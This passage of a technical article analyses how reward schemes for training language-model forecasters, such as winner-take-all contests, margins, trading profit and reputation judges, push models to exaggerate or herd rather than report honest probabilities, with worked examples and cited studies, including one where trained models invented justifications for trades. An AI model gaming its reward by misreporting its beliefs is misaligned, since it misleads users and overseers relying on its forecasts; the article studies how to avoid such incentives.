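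The reward can also push the model's report to the wrong side of the price. If the price is 0.90 and the model's honest belief is 0.70, an honest report wins only when the event does not happen, or 30% of the time. A report of 0.95 wins 70% of the time, even though the evidence suggests that 0.90 is already too high. To maximize its chance of winning, the model should report above the price whenever it believes the event is more likely than not, whatever the price is. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example with two human forecasters who believe 0.8 and 0.9. If both report honestly, the first expects to win with probability 0.2, but can raise this to 0.8 by reporting more than 0.9.

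#### Scoring a batch of questions

A developer might try to fix this by rewarding the model for beating the market's total Brier score over many questions, but this can recreate the incentive from example B to nearly copy the market. Take 100 independent questions like example A. If the model makes the same report on all of them, it wins when the share of events that happen is closer to its report than to the market's 0.60. A report just above 0.60 wins if more than 60 events happen, which occurs 98% of the time. The honest report of 0.70 needs more than 65 and wins 84% of the time, while 0.80 needs more than 70 and wins 46% of the time. With a much larger batch, the honest report also wins almost every time, so the model gains little by copying.

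#### Requiring a margin of victory

Requiring the model to win by a margin prevents near-copying but can reward exaggeration. Suppose that on a single question like example A, the model must improve on the market's Brier score by at least 0.1. If the event happens, the market scores 0.16, so the model must score 0.06 or less, which requires a report of at least 0.755. The honest report of 0.70 never wins. A report of 0.51 or less can win if the event doesn't happen, but the chance of that is only 30%, so the model does best by exaggerating to 0.755 or higher.

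With a margin of 0.2, no report can win if the event happens, because even a perfect score improves on the market's by only 0.16. Only reports of 0.40 or less can win, and they win if the event doesn't happen. A model that believes the probability is 0.70 therefore does best by reporting 0.40 or less.

Margins have a simpler effect in example B. Suppose the model must come closer to the outcome than the baseline does by at least m points. A report less than m points from the baseline can never win, and moving further away than necessary reduces the chance of winning. The best report is therefore exactly m points from the baseline. This is herding if m is 3, exaggeration if m is 8, and honest only if m is 5. The model's evidence affects only the direction of the forecast, because the developer's choice of margin sets its size.

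#### Adding a bonus for winning

Adding a bonus for coming first to a proper score typically pushes reports toward 0 or 1. In *Probability elicitation, scoring rules, and competition among forecasters* (2007), Lichtendahl and Winkler consider the best reply to an honest rival and the equilibrium when the rival also wants to win.

Suppose the rival's hidden report is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.50 and 0.90, whether or not the event happens. Raising the model's report by 0.01 within that range then increases its chance of winning by 0.025 if the event happens and reduces it by 0.025 if it doesn't. If the model assigns the event a probability of 0.70, its overall chance of winning rises by 0.01. When the reward is the negative Brier score plus a bonus of w for winning, the best report is 0.70 + w/2, so a bonus of 0.1 moves it to 0.75.

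When the model can see its rival's forecast, the bonus can make its best forecast jump instead. Suppose the model believes the probability is 0.70 and is trying to beat a price. If the price is 0.60, reporting 0.70 already gives the model the best available chance of the bonus, so the bonus changes nothing. If the price is 0.90, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting 0.70 when the bonus is below 0.1, and just above 0.90 when the bonus is larger.

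#### More opponents

With more opponents, some forecasters should bet on the unlikely outcome. Suppose several forecasters all believe 0.70 and the best Brier score wins, with tied winners splitting the prize. If there are four and all report 1.00, they always tie and each gets a quarter of the prize. One who switched to 0.00 would instead have a 30% chance of taking the whole prize, which is worth more. With two or three forecasters, an equal share is worth more than that 30% chance, so none of them gains by switching. In a large group, the equilibrium is for 70% of the forecasters to report 1.00 and 30% to report 0.00. This is Laster and colleagues' result applied to a yes-or-no event. The reports still average 0.70, although no forecaster gives that number.

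Contestants have used this kind of reasoning in practice. Witkowski and colleagues report that Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 competition to forecast college basketball games on the data-science platform Kaggle, built one model of the games and another of competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish. Reinforcement learning can carry out a similar search without an explicit model of the competitors, because it reinforces whichever reports win.

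### How many contestants win

Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2004), in *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, study contests that can have more than one winner. If fewer than half the contestants win, a contestant should choose a riskier performance that is less correlated with the others'. If more than half win, a contestant should herd, choosing a safer performance that is more correlated with the others'. In the paper's model, the advice about risk holds whatever the other contestants do.

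The next table shows the effect for a contestant of average ability in a large field whose performances follow a bell curve. The contestant can change only the spread of their own performance.

| Spread relative to rivals | Chance of finishing in the top 10% | Chance of finishing in the top 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Equal | 10% | 90% |
| Double | 26% | 74% |

Correlation between contestants' errors matters because rank depends on relative performance. A contestant who makes the same errors as the others will rarely be far ahead or far behind, which helps it avoid last place but makes it less likely to finish first. By the same reasoning, rewarding only the best of eight sampled forecasts encourages variety and risk, while penalising only the worst encourages uniformity.

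In a contest with one opponent, half the contestants win, so extra spread neither helps nor hurts contestants who are equally good on average. It hurts the better contestant, who would win more often if luck mattered less. This also helps explain why a model with useful evidence does well by staying close to a single baseline. Over the batch of 100 questions, moving from 0.70 to just above 0.60 reduces the role of luck more than it reduces the model's expected lead over the market.

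*Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (2020) finds that a lower standard for winning can help an organiser pick better contestants, because contestants then have less incentive to take risks and selection depends more on ability. Risk-taking also limits what the organiser gains by admitting more contestants, so a smaller field can be better.

### Lotteries that restore honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic rule for choosing the winner can always make the honest forecast strictly better than every alternative. A forecaster can report any of infinitely many probabilities, but a deterministic rule has only finitely many possible results. Some reports must therefore lead to the same result, and a forecaster whose honest report is among them has no reason to prefer it to the others.

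Their solution is to choose the winner by a weighted lottery. Each of the n forecasters starts with an equal chance, which then rises or falls with their relative score:

chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

The score must be proper and lie between 0 and 1; one minus the Brier score is an example. The chances always add up to one. The formula adapts the competitive payments of Kilgour and Gerchak described in the previous section. Honest forecasting is the best strategy for the same reason as before, even if the forecaster thinks the rivals are better informed. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores would also make the chances add up to one, but it would bias the forecasts because the divisor depends on the outcome.

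The following table compares the lottery with an ordinary contest for three forecasters on example A, assuming the true chance is 70%.

| Report | Chance of winning if the best score wins | Chance of winning the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 30% | 33.2% |
| 0.70 | 0% | 33.7% |
| 0.80 | 70% | 33.2% |

The lottery favours the honest forecaster only slightly, so the prize is almost random. When n forecasters compete on a single event, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster in a field of ten wins at most 20% of the time. A better rule may not exist. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, for two forecasters and one event, under mild conditions, no other contest that rewards honest forecasts and always favours the more accurate forecaster can favour them more strongly.

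This drawback matters only when the developer has to pick a winner, for example when choosing which of several models to deploy. A training reward can be any number, so the developer can use the difference in scores as the reward. For any report, a lottery would give the same expected reward but add noise to each update.

With many questions, the organiser can hold a separate lottery for each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Witkowski and colleagues show that if the questions are independent, the probability that this selects the most accurate forecaster approaches 100% as the number of questions grows. Forecasters still do best by reporting honestly, as long as they believe that the outcome of one question and their rivals' reports on it give no information about the other questions.

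However, this approach can require many questions. For the three forecasters in the table, the organiser would need roughly 100,000 questions to be about 98% sure that the honest forecaster had won more lotteries than a given rival. Comparing their total Brier scores would give the same confidence after about 340 questions, provided that the forecasters were honest without the lottery. An organiser choosing among models that are already trained and fixed can usually assume this, because the models can't adjust their forecasts to the contest. If the organiser then trains new models to win the same comparison, those models have an incentive to distort their forecasts.

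*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) proves that, under any rule, a contest that reliably picks a forecaster within ε of the best needs a number of events that grows at least as fast as log(n)/ε², where n is the number of forecasters. Halving the acceptable gap ε therefore quadruples the minimum number of events, while adding forecasters raises it only slowly.

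The lottery formula can't use the logarithmic score, because that score has no lower bound. Witkowski and colleagues also prove that no smooth contest that rewards honest forecasts and treats all forecasters alike can rank them by their logarithmic scores.

Related questions also provide less information than their number suggests. If 100 questions all depend on the same election result, they may provide little more information than one, and if the questions are identical, no contest can reliably find the best forecaster. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) addresses this problem with a less demanding standard than strict honesty. Under this standard, a contest must pick a nearly optimal forecaster with high probability as long as nobody submits a dominated report, which is roughly one that the forecaster could improve on regardless of what the others did.

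## Rewards paid as trading profit against a market price

A developer can also let a model trade against a market price and use its profit as the reward. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a market's payoff rule as the reward that agents learn from. Profit avoids one fault of the contest rewards in the previous section. If the price is 0.90 and the model's belief is 0.70, a contest reward favours a report above 0.90, while a model rewarded for profit expects to make money by betting against the event. But profit also depends on how much the model stakes. If its stakes grow with its disagreement with the price and its trades don't move the price, the most profitable report is the most extreme one.

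### Why a less accurate forecaster can earn more

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, prove that a forecaster with a worse Brier score can earn a higher return. In their example, an event has a true chance of 0.60 and a price of 0.50. One forecaster reports 0.45 and has an expected Brier score of 0.2625. Another reports 0.90 and has a worse expected score of 0.33. The first bets against the event and loses 0.10 per contract on average, while the second bets on it and gains 0.10. The second forecaster profits because 0.90, though much too high, is on the same side of the price as the true chance.

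The Prophet Arena benchmark bets $1 on every market, choosing "yes" if the forecast is above the market price and "no" if it is below. In example A, where the price is 0.60 and the honest belief is 0.70, every report above 0.60 returns an average of $1.17 per dollar bet. Training a model on this reward would therefore not favor a report of 0.70 over one of 0.61 or 1.00.

In the benchmark's results, too, better accuracy did not always bring higher profit. GPT-5 had a slightly better Brier score than the market (0.184 against 0.187) but got back only $0.94 per dollar. Claude Sonnet 4 had a worse Brier score than Grok-4 but a higher return, although the margins of error on the returns overlap.

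### The profit decomposition

Gu and colleagues study stakes that depend on the size of the disagreement. For a yes-or-no contract with price q and a report of p, take the rule that buys 2(p − q) contracts, where a negative number means betting against the event. Each contract costs q and pays Y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The profit is then

2(p − q)(Y − q) = [(q − Y)² − (p − Y)²] + (p − q)²

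Multiplying out both sides confirms that they are equal. The square brackets contain the score gap, which is the amount by which the report's Brier score improves on the price's. The last term is the divergence between report and price. A large purchase also pushes the price up, so the later contracts cost more than the first. Allowing for this gives

expected profit = score gap + divergence − loss from moving the price

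Gu and colleagues prove this for every proper score, each with its own staking rule and measure of divergence. Because the divergence is never negative, a forecaster who beats the market on the score always makes an expected profit if the price doesn't move. A forecaster who does worse than the market can also make an expected profit.

In their example, the forecast is 0.90, the price is 0.50 and the true chance is 0.60, so the forecast is three times as far from the truth as the price is. The score gap is −0.16 and the divergence is 0.32, so the forecaster still makes a profit of 0.16. They add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which makes their stakes and all three figures double what the formula above gives.

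They also prove that essentially no other staking rule guarantees a profit to every forecaster who beats the market. With three or more outcomes, a forecaster who beats the market can still lose money by betting only on the outcome where forecast and price differ most.

### The best report when the price is fixed

Gu and colleagues ask how to bet, given a forecast. A developer who trains on profit instead needs to know which forecast earns the most under a given betting rule. The answer below is derived from their formula, but they do not report it.

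In example A the expected profit is 2(p − 0.60)(0.70 − 0.60), or 0.2(p − 0.60), which rises linearly with the report p.

| Report | Score gap | Divergence | Expected profit at a fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 (honest) | +0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.90 | −0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 1.00 | −0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The best report is 1.00, which earns four times as much as the honest one. If the price were 0.90, the best report for the same belief of 0.70 would be 0.00. A reader would then see a forecast of zero for an event that is likely given the model's evidence. Readers can learn from these reports only whether the model's belief is above or below the price.

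Standard GRPO can even put the model on the wrong side of the trade. Profit rises with the report if the event happens and falls with it if the event doesn't, and the price affects only how steeply. Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes this difference in steepness, so the price no longer has any effect. Training then pushes reports up after a "yes" and down after a "no" with equal force. With a price of 0.90 and a belief of 0.70, reports would move toward 1.00, and the model would buy a contract it should sell. Without the division, reports would move toward 0.00, which is the profitable side but still an extreme exaggeration.

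### When trades move the price

An automated market maker is a program that sells contracts and raises the price with every purchase. In the version that corresponds to the Brier score, buying 2(p − q) contracts moves the price from q to p. The average price paid is halfway between the two, so the purchase costs (p − q)² more than it would at the original price. This extra cost equals the divergence, and Gu and colleagues show that the two cancel in every market of this kind. Profit then equals the score gap, so the honest 0.70 is again the best report in example A, as with any reward that subtracts the market's score.

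Real markets can fall on either side of this case, so the same reward formula can produce exaggeration, honesty or herding depending on how many other people are trading. If the same purchase moves the price only half as far, the extra cost is halved and the best report in example A becomes 0.80, which is an exaggeration. If it moves the price a quarter as far, the best report is 1.00. If it moves the price twice as far, as it might in a very thin market, the best report is 0.65, which is herding.

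Kalshi and Polymarket, the largest prediction markets, now match buyers with sellers through order books, where a small trade may hardly move the price. In a training environment built from archived prices, the model's trades don't move the price unless the developer adds that effect, so the fixed-price case applies. Adding exactly the right amount of price movement would restore the incentive to forecast honestly, but profit would then equal a difference in scores, which the developer could have used as the reward from the start.

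### Betting on a number

The incentive is similar when the model forecasts a quantity. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate US economic indicators every hour before the official release. Prediction markets divide the possible values into ranges and sell a contract on each. One of the study's scores is the return on a simulated $1 bet on the range containing the model's latest estimate. Zhao and colleagues designed this score to reward a model for beating the crowd, and they used it for evaluation, not training.

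Trading profit would favour exaggeration if it were used as a training reward. The expected return on a range depends on the ratio of the model's probability for it to its price, so the best range to name is the one the market underprices most, which usually isn't the most likely one. In example B the consensus is 0, the private signal is 10 and the honest forecast is 5. If the ranges are narrow and prices reflect the common prior, naming the range around 5 gives an expected return of about 60%, while naming the one around 10 gives about 82%, so the best report is the raw signal. This happens because the price already reflects the consensus, and dividing by the price cancels the weight that an honest forecast would give to the consensus.

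### Accuracy and profit in 18 models

Gu and colleagues applied their betting rules to 94,453 forecasts of Kalshi and Polymarket events by 18 models, counting the same model with a different prompt as a separate model. The next table shows some of the results with stakes based on the Brier score, all as percentages of the money staked.

| Model | Score gap | Divergence | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
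| Gemini 3.1 Pro (prompt B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 |
| GPT-5.5 (prompt B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 |
| Qwen 3.5+ (prompt B) | −58.4 | +64.0 | +5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −52.4 | +45.6 | −6.8 |

Claude Fable 5 was more accurate than the market and made money. GPT-5.5 with prompt B also made money despite being less accurate than the market, because its forecasts differed more from market prices. Its shortfall in accuracy was small, with an unweighted average of 0.0059 and a 95% interval that just includes zero. The interval for the stake-weighted figure in the table excludes zero.

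Five of the 18 were more accurate than the market, and all five made a profit clearly above zero. Of the 13 that were less accurate, five still made money, but only GPT-5.5 with prompt B made more than chance could easily explain. In practice, accuracy was still the more dependable way to make a profit. However, these models weren't trained on profit, so training hadn't pushed them to exploit the divergence term.

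Bet sizing mattered about as much as forecasting. With equal stakes on every market, Claude Fable 5's return would have been about 2% instead of 29%. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) also reports a small preliminary test in which changing the rules for choosing and sizing bets improved returns with the same forecaster. A developer who wants trading profit can therefore train the forecaster on a proper score and use a separate rule to place bets, so that the forecasts can still be read as probabilities.

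The returns in the table divide profit by money spent. If a developer used them for training, the model would also have an incentive to bet only on the question with the highest return per dollar and copy the price on all the others. Suppose the model answers example A and a second question where the price is 0.20 and its honest belief is 0.30. If it reports honestly on both, it spends 0.16 in total and earns 0.04 on average, a return of 25%. If it copies the price on example A, it makes no bet there, and its return rises to 50%.

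### How far and how reliably models disagree

Gu and colleagues also classified twelve models, mostly older than those above, by how often they stay close to the price and whether their larger disagreements with it are as reliable as their smaller ones. The models fell into three groups. Returns in the table use the Brier-based rule for the conservative models and the logarithmic rule for the others.

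| Type | Forecasts within 0.15 of the price | Chance of being on the right side as disagreement grows | Score gap | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative (Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.6) | 91% | Roughly constant | +0.001 | +15.8% |
| Brittle (seven models, including Grok 4.1 Fast) | 80% | Falls steeply, from over 50% to under 30% | −0.054 | −8.6% |
| Dispersed (LLaMA 4 Maverick, Qwen 3 235B, DeepSeek R1) | 64% | Falls gradually | −0.120 | −7.2% |

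The brittle models were more accurate on average and better calibrated than the dispersed ones, but they lost about as much money because their boldest bets were their worst.

To separate style from accuracy, the researchers then simulated forecasters with identical Brier scores. They added a fourth, aggressive type, which disagrees with the market by small amounts less often but is equally reliable whatever the size of the disagreement. When all four beat the market by the same amount, returns ranged from 38% for the aggressive type to 49% for the conservative one. When all four lost to it by the same amount, the dispersed type lost 30% and the conservative type 77%. The sizes of these returns aren't realistic, since the winning conservative forecaster had to move to the correct side of the price 99.9% of the time to reach the target score. But the spread between types shows how much profit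 can vary at the same level of accuracy.

Training on profit at a fixed price would make these types harder to tell apart. A conservative model's small, reliable disagreements with the price would grow, because larger ones earn more. Where a brittle model's large disagreements lose money, the reward would push its reports past the price to the opposite extreme, rather than back to a modest disagreement.

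### Fees, spreads and risk

The simulated profits for the 18 models account for some of the costs that restrain real traders, because the simulation used recorded buying prices for both "yes" and "no", which add up to more than 1. But it assumed that trades didn't move prices.

Costs of this kind don't remove the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose that in example A a "yes" contract costs 0.62 and a "no" contract costs 0.42. A report between 0.58 and 0.62 leads to no bet. For a report p above 0.62, the expected profit is 0.16(p − 0.62), which keeps rising until p reaches 1.00. A fixed fee per contract has the same effect. Costs keep a model with weak evidence out of the market, but a model with enough evidence to trade should still make its report as extreme as possible.

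Gu and colleagues also ran a live test on Kalshi. Gemini 3 traded for 26 days with $200 and ended with $360.67 after paying $26.31 in fees, a gain of 80%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the gain was 24%. One market, on the size of the US oil reserve, accounted for $45.65 of the profit. Its trade there relied on the official figure being measured before an announced release of oil began to affect it. The test shows that the method can make money despite real fees and unfilled orders, but a month of trading with $200 is weak evidence of long-run profit, and the researchers present the test only as a feasibility check.

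The live system adjusted its positions every two hours, so part of its profit came from price changes before the events were decided. The decomposition for this kind of trading uses the next market price in place of the truth, so a developer who values positions at tomorrow's price rewards the model for predicting that price.

Risk changes the incentive more than fees do. The Kelly rule, a standard formula for repeated betting, stakes the fraction of wealth that maximizes the expected growth of log wealth if the forecast is right. In example A, it stakes 25% of the model's money after a report of 0.70 and 50% after a report of 0.80. If the reward is the change in log wealth, the honest report of 0.70 earns 0.022 on average, while the report of 0.80 loses 0.007. A report of 1.00 stakes everything and risks an infinite loss. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives the general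 formula, in which expected growth equals the model's advantage over the market in logarithmic score, so honest reporting is best even at a fixed price.

The Kelly reward works because its staking rule places the bet that would maximise the reward if the report were true, so a truthful report gets the best bet. Stakes of 2(p − q) are smaller than those that maximise plain profit, and a model rewarded for plain profit can enlarge them only by exaggerating.

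The Kelly reward gives models an incentive to be honest, but that doesn't make it safe or profitable. In the data on 18 models, Kelly betting wiped out many of the simulated bankrolls, because it sizes each bet as if the model's disagreement with the price were a real advantage. Grady and colleagues used the change in log wealth to score models that bet through a season of English football. Every model they tested in early 2026 lost money on average, with the best losing 8%. The bookmakers' odds included a margin of about 5.3%. The models chose their own stakes, so this reward would make the belief implied by a bet honest, rather than a stated probability.

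### Language models trained on trading profit

Several 2026 studies train language models on trading results, but none of those described here reports whether training moved probability forecasts toward or away from market prices. The exaggeration derived above is therefore still a prediction. *FinSMART* (2026) trained a model to read financial news using a reward that treats gains and losses differently, and reports higher profits than an earlier model trained on labelled examples. *Trade-R1* (2026) found that training on market returns produced "momentum machines" that memorised patterns and invented justifications for their trades. To counter this, it also scored whether the evidence, reasoning and decision agreed.

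*Janus-Q* (2026) trained a model with GRPO on profit after costs, with a penalty related to the strength of the trade and equal caps on gains and losses. A penalty on large stakes works much like price movement and should restrain exaggeration. Equal caps can do harm in training on prediction-market contracts. A $1 bet on a contract priced at 0.05 wins $19 or loses $1, so it earns $1 on average if the true chance of winning is 0.10. If gains and losses are both capped at $1, the same bet loses $0.80 on average, and the model learns to avoid it.

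The closest experiment measures orders instead of forecasts. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained small language models on profit in a simulated market where traders privately learn an asset's value and their orders move its price. In one setting, two copies of a model with 0.6 billion parameters learned to set their orders equal to the asset value given in their prompt. Competitive traders would have ordered about 1.4 times as much. The model placed the same order when it traded alone, although a lone trader should have ordered twice as much. A model with 1.7 billion parameters ended close to the competitive level.

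Tran and Yu conclude that training teaches these models which actions earn reward, but only among actions they readily try. The same limit could hide exaggeration in a forecasting model. If a model starts by copying the price it sees, it places no bets and every sampled report earns zero, so training has nothing to reinforce until some reports differ from the price.

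## Rewards for looking well informed or for matching the consensus

Rewarding a model for trading profit at a fixed price favours exaggeration. Herding is more likely when a developer rewards the model for seeming well informed or for matching the consensus. A reward for seeming well informed can favour a different forecast from a reward for accuracy. An accuracy score measures how far the forecast was from the outcome, whereas a judge of ability uses the forecast to guess how good the forecaster's evidence was.

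### How a judge of ability rewards herding

Ottaviani and Sørensen model a forecaster who wants to look talented, where talent means receiving accurate signals. The forecaster sees a private signal and publishes a forecast. A judge, such as an employer or client, later learns the outcome and uses it and the forecast to estimate the forecaster's talent, which neither of them knows beforehand. The closer the signal was to the outcome, the higher the estimate.

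The judge never sees the signal and has to infer it from the forecast. In example B, the consensus is 0, the signal is 10 and the honest forecast is 5, because an honest forecaster gives the signal half the weight. A judge who expects honesty will double a forecast of 5 and infer a signal of 10. But the forecaster expects the outcome to be around 5, so a signal of 10 will probably look too high. A signal of 5 would look best on average, and the forecaster has to report 2.5 to make the judge infer it.

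The forecaster has in effect applied the honest weight twice. With τ for the precision of the signal and ν for the precision of the prior, the best report to a judge who expects honesty is

best report = (τ/(τ+ν))² × signal + [1 − (τ/(τ+ν))²] × consensus

Reporting 2.5 instead of 5 raises the expected squared error of the forecast from 50 to 56.25, but lowers the expected squared gap between the outcome and the inferred signal from 75 to 50. The judge's opinion depends on that gap.

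The next table compares this weight with the weight from the winner-take-all contest, using the same prior as example B.

| Standard deviation of the signal's error | Honest weight on the signal | Weight when a judge rates talent | Weight in a large contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.28 |

Both rewards distort forecasts most when the evidence is poor, but in opposite directions. In the last row, the forecaster who wants to look talented moves only a tenth as far from the consensus as the evidence supports.

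A developer can avoid this by committing in advance to grade each forecast by its distance from the outcome, which makes honest forecasting the best strategy again. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that a naive judge has the same effect. Herding arises because the judge tries to infer the forecaster's signal from the forecast. If the judge instead mistakes the forecast for the signal, a forecaster who wants to appear to have had a signal of 5 reports 5.

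Combining the judge's rating with an accuracy score reduces the bias without removing it. If the reward equally penalises the forecast's squared error and the squared gap between the outcome and the inferred signal, the best report in example B is 3.

### When the judge learns to expect herding

Suppose the judge notices that forecasters report a quarter of their signal, and starts multiplying forecasts by four. A report of 2.5 again reveals a signal of 10, so the forecaster does better to report 1.25. Each time the judge adjusts, the best report halves. No reporting rule that lets the judge recover the signal exactly can be an equilibrium, because the forecaster would always rather appear to have had a signal of 5.

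Equilibrium reports are vague instead. In one equilibrium, the forecaster reveals only whether the signal was above or below the consensus. In example B, "above" amounts to a forecast of 5.64, the average outcome when the signal is positive. Signals of 2 and 30 both lead to this report, although the honest forecasts would be 1 and 15. The report overstates the evidence from the first signal and understates it from the second, but it is right on average across all the cases in which the forecaster says "above", so in that sense it isn't shaded towards the consensus. These reports are less precise than honest forecasts, with an expected squared error of 68 rather than 50. Always repeating the consensus would give 100. There is always another equilibrium in which the forecaster says the same thing whatever the signal and the judge ignores the report.

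Training against a fixed judge model wouldn't lead to this equilibrium, because the judge doesn't adjust as the model's forecasts change. If the judge treats forecasts as honest summaries of the evidence, training should push reports towards 2.5 and keep them there. If the developer keeps retraining the judge on the model's latest forecasts, reports should move closer to the consensus with each round or lose detail. These predictions assume that the judge infers the quality of the evidence. A judge that mainly rewards confident prose would create different incentives.

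In *Reputational cheap talk* (2006), Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that full honesty is almost never an equilibrium when signals vary continuously. The exceptions are unusual cases, such as when experts have no prior information or when each signal is either exactly right or pure noise. Competition doesn't generally help. If the experts' signals are independent given the outcome, an expert who cares about relative reputation reports the same way as one who cares only about their own. This result doesn't cover a market that gives everything to the expert with the highest reputation.

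Honest reporting is more likely when the signal can take only two values. The forecaster can then report the signal truthfully as long as it points to the outcome they now think more likely. Suppose the price is 0.60, as in example A, but the model's evidence counts against the event and lowers its belief to 0.55. If the model can report only whether its evidence was for or against, and the judge trusts it, its best choice is to say "for", because the event is still more likely than not. It should say "against" only if its belief falls below 0.50.

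### Copying earlier forecasters

Concern for reputation can also lead people to copy whoever spoke first. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) shows that managers who care about their standing in the labour market may imitate other managers' investments and ignore their own information. In their explanation, able managers tend to make the same mistakes, so agreeing with another manager suggests ability. In a comment on the paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) show that this tendency strengthens herding but is necessary for it only in a special case.

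Suppose a project has a 0.60 chance of success, and two managers receive independent signals of equal quality. A bad signal alone would make failure more likely. The first manager gets a good signal and invests. The second gets a bad signal, which cancels out the first and returns the chance to 0.60. Success is still more likely than failure, so the second manager has a better chance of looking right by investing. The second manager therefore invests whether the signal is good or bad, and observers learn nothing from the decision. With a long enough sequence of managers, herding is certain to start, whatever the initial odds.

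*Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior* (Trueman, 1994) derives both forms of herding for stock analysts. In its model, their forecasts are too close to prior earnings expectations and to forecasts other analysts have already announced.

### Forecasters who know their own ability

Trueman's analysts know how able they are, unlike the forecasters in the basic model. Knowing this can also lead forecasters to exaggerate, because abler forecasters trust their signals more, so their honest forecasts are further from the consensus.

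Suppose the signal errors in example B have a standard deviation of 3.3 for able forecasters and 30 for weak ones. An honest able forecaster lands more than 8 points from the consensus 40% of the time, and an honest weak one about 1% of the time. A bold forecast is therefore evidence of ability, and can still be after the judge learns the outcome. Suppose the judge initially thought the two types equally likely, and the outcome is 5. A perfectly accurate forecast of 5 gives odds of 3 to 1 that the forecaster is able, but a forecast of 8 gives odds of more than 11 to 1, because a weak forecaster would hardly ever report it.

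In this normal model, Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that forecasters who know their own ability gain by exaggerating if the judge expects honest forecasts. If the judge expects them to report their raw signals, they gain by herding. Once the judge allows for such incentives, the bias can't run in only one direction. Among forecasters who give the same report, some overstate their evidence and others understate it.

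Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, find both biases in the career of a manager who makes repeated investment decisions and wants to look like a fast learner. The manager exaggerates new information at first, but later becomes too conservative and won't change the investments when new information arrives. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that observers in that model never see the outcome, whereas forecasters in their own model are cautious because observers check forecasts against the outcome.

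This reversal can matter even for a language model without deep self-knowledge, as long as its forecasts vary with the quality of its evidence, for example with whether a search found relevant documents. If weak evidence usually leads to forecasts near the consensus, a judge can learn to treat bold forecasts as a sign of competence, and training can then produce bold forecasts that the evidence doesn't support.

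A forecaster can also protect their reputation by staying silent, if that is allowed. Smirnov and Starkov (2026) study an analyst who knows their own competence and chooses when to make a prediction. Any prediction hurts the analyst's reputation in the short run, and later predictions hurt it more, while silence gradually improves it. A developer who rewards perceived competence and lets the model decline questions might therefore get fewer forecasts.

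### A laboratory test of reputational herding

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the theory with balls that had a coloured shell and a hidden coloured core. Each ball came from one of two equally likely urns. In one urn the shell always matched the core, while in the other it gave no information about the core. A reporter learned the colour of the shell and sent a report to an evaluator. The evaluator saw the report and the core, then estimated the chance that the ball came from the informative urn. The reporter earned more when this estimate was higher. Blue cores were more common than orange ones, and reporters could lie only by calling an orange shell blue.

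When 60% of the cores were blue, a core with an orange shell was twice as likely to be orange as blue. Honest reporting could therefore be an equilibrium, but always reporting blue was one too. When 80% were blue, a core with an orange shell still had a 57% chance of being blue, and the only equilibrium was to always report blue.

Once they had some experience, reporters told the truth 49% of the time in the 60% condition and 37% in the 80% condition. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but many individuals didn't behave as predicted. About 41% of reporters mostly lied in both conditions, and 30% mostly told the truth in both. Only 15% mostly told the truth in the 60% condition and mostly lied in the 80% condition.

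The evaluators' behavior matched the theory less closely. When a reporter said blue but the core was orange, evaluators put the chance of an informative urn at 35% on average in the 60% condition and 30% in the 80% condition. Given how often reporters lied, the correct figures were 40% and 44%. Evaluators punished errors more harshly in the 80% condition, where an error was more likely to come from a lie than from bad evidence. This reduced the incentive to lie in that condition, but lying still raised a reporter's expected rating by about 10 percentage points.

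Meloso and colleagues also replaced the evaluators with a computer program that treated every report as truthful. In the 60% condition, where the reporter's evidence outweighed the consensus, this raised truthful reporting by 17 percentage points, to about two thirds. It made no difference in the 80% condition, where the consensus was too strong for the evidence to outweigh. A program that learned from the reporters' behaviour did no better than human evaluators in either condition. Because reporters could lie only towards the more common colour, the experiment couldn't have detected exaggeration.

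### Market prices as training labels

A developer can also remove the judge and reward the model directly for matching the consensus. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, an Oxford thesis by Amit Levy, does this with Polymarket prices, mainly because single outcomes are noisy. When rewarded on outcomes, a model that correctly gives a die a one-in-six chance of landing on six never earns the maximum reward, and whenever a six comes up, it scores worse than a model that was certain of a six.

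In example A, the price is 0.60 and the honest belief is 0.70. A Brier reward based on outcomes gives the honest report an average advantage of only 0.01 over a copy of the price, and it takes hundreds of such questions to distinguish that advantage from luck. A reward for closeness to the price doesn't depend on luck, but it is always highest for a report of 0.60.

Whether training on prices causes herding depends on what information the market has. Suppose the price accurately reflects all the model's information and more, and the model can't see the price. The model then does best by predicting the average price of questions that look alike to it, which equals the share of those questions that come true. In this case, training on prices leads to the honest forecast with less noise than training on outcomes would. In example A, however, the model has evidence that the market lacks, and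 training on prices penalises it for using that evidence. The model also learns the market's errors. If contracts priced at 0.10 pay out only 7% of the time, the model still learns to forecast 0.10.

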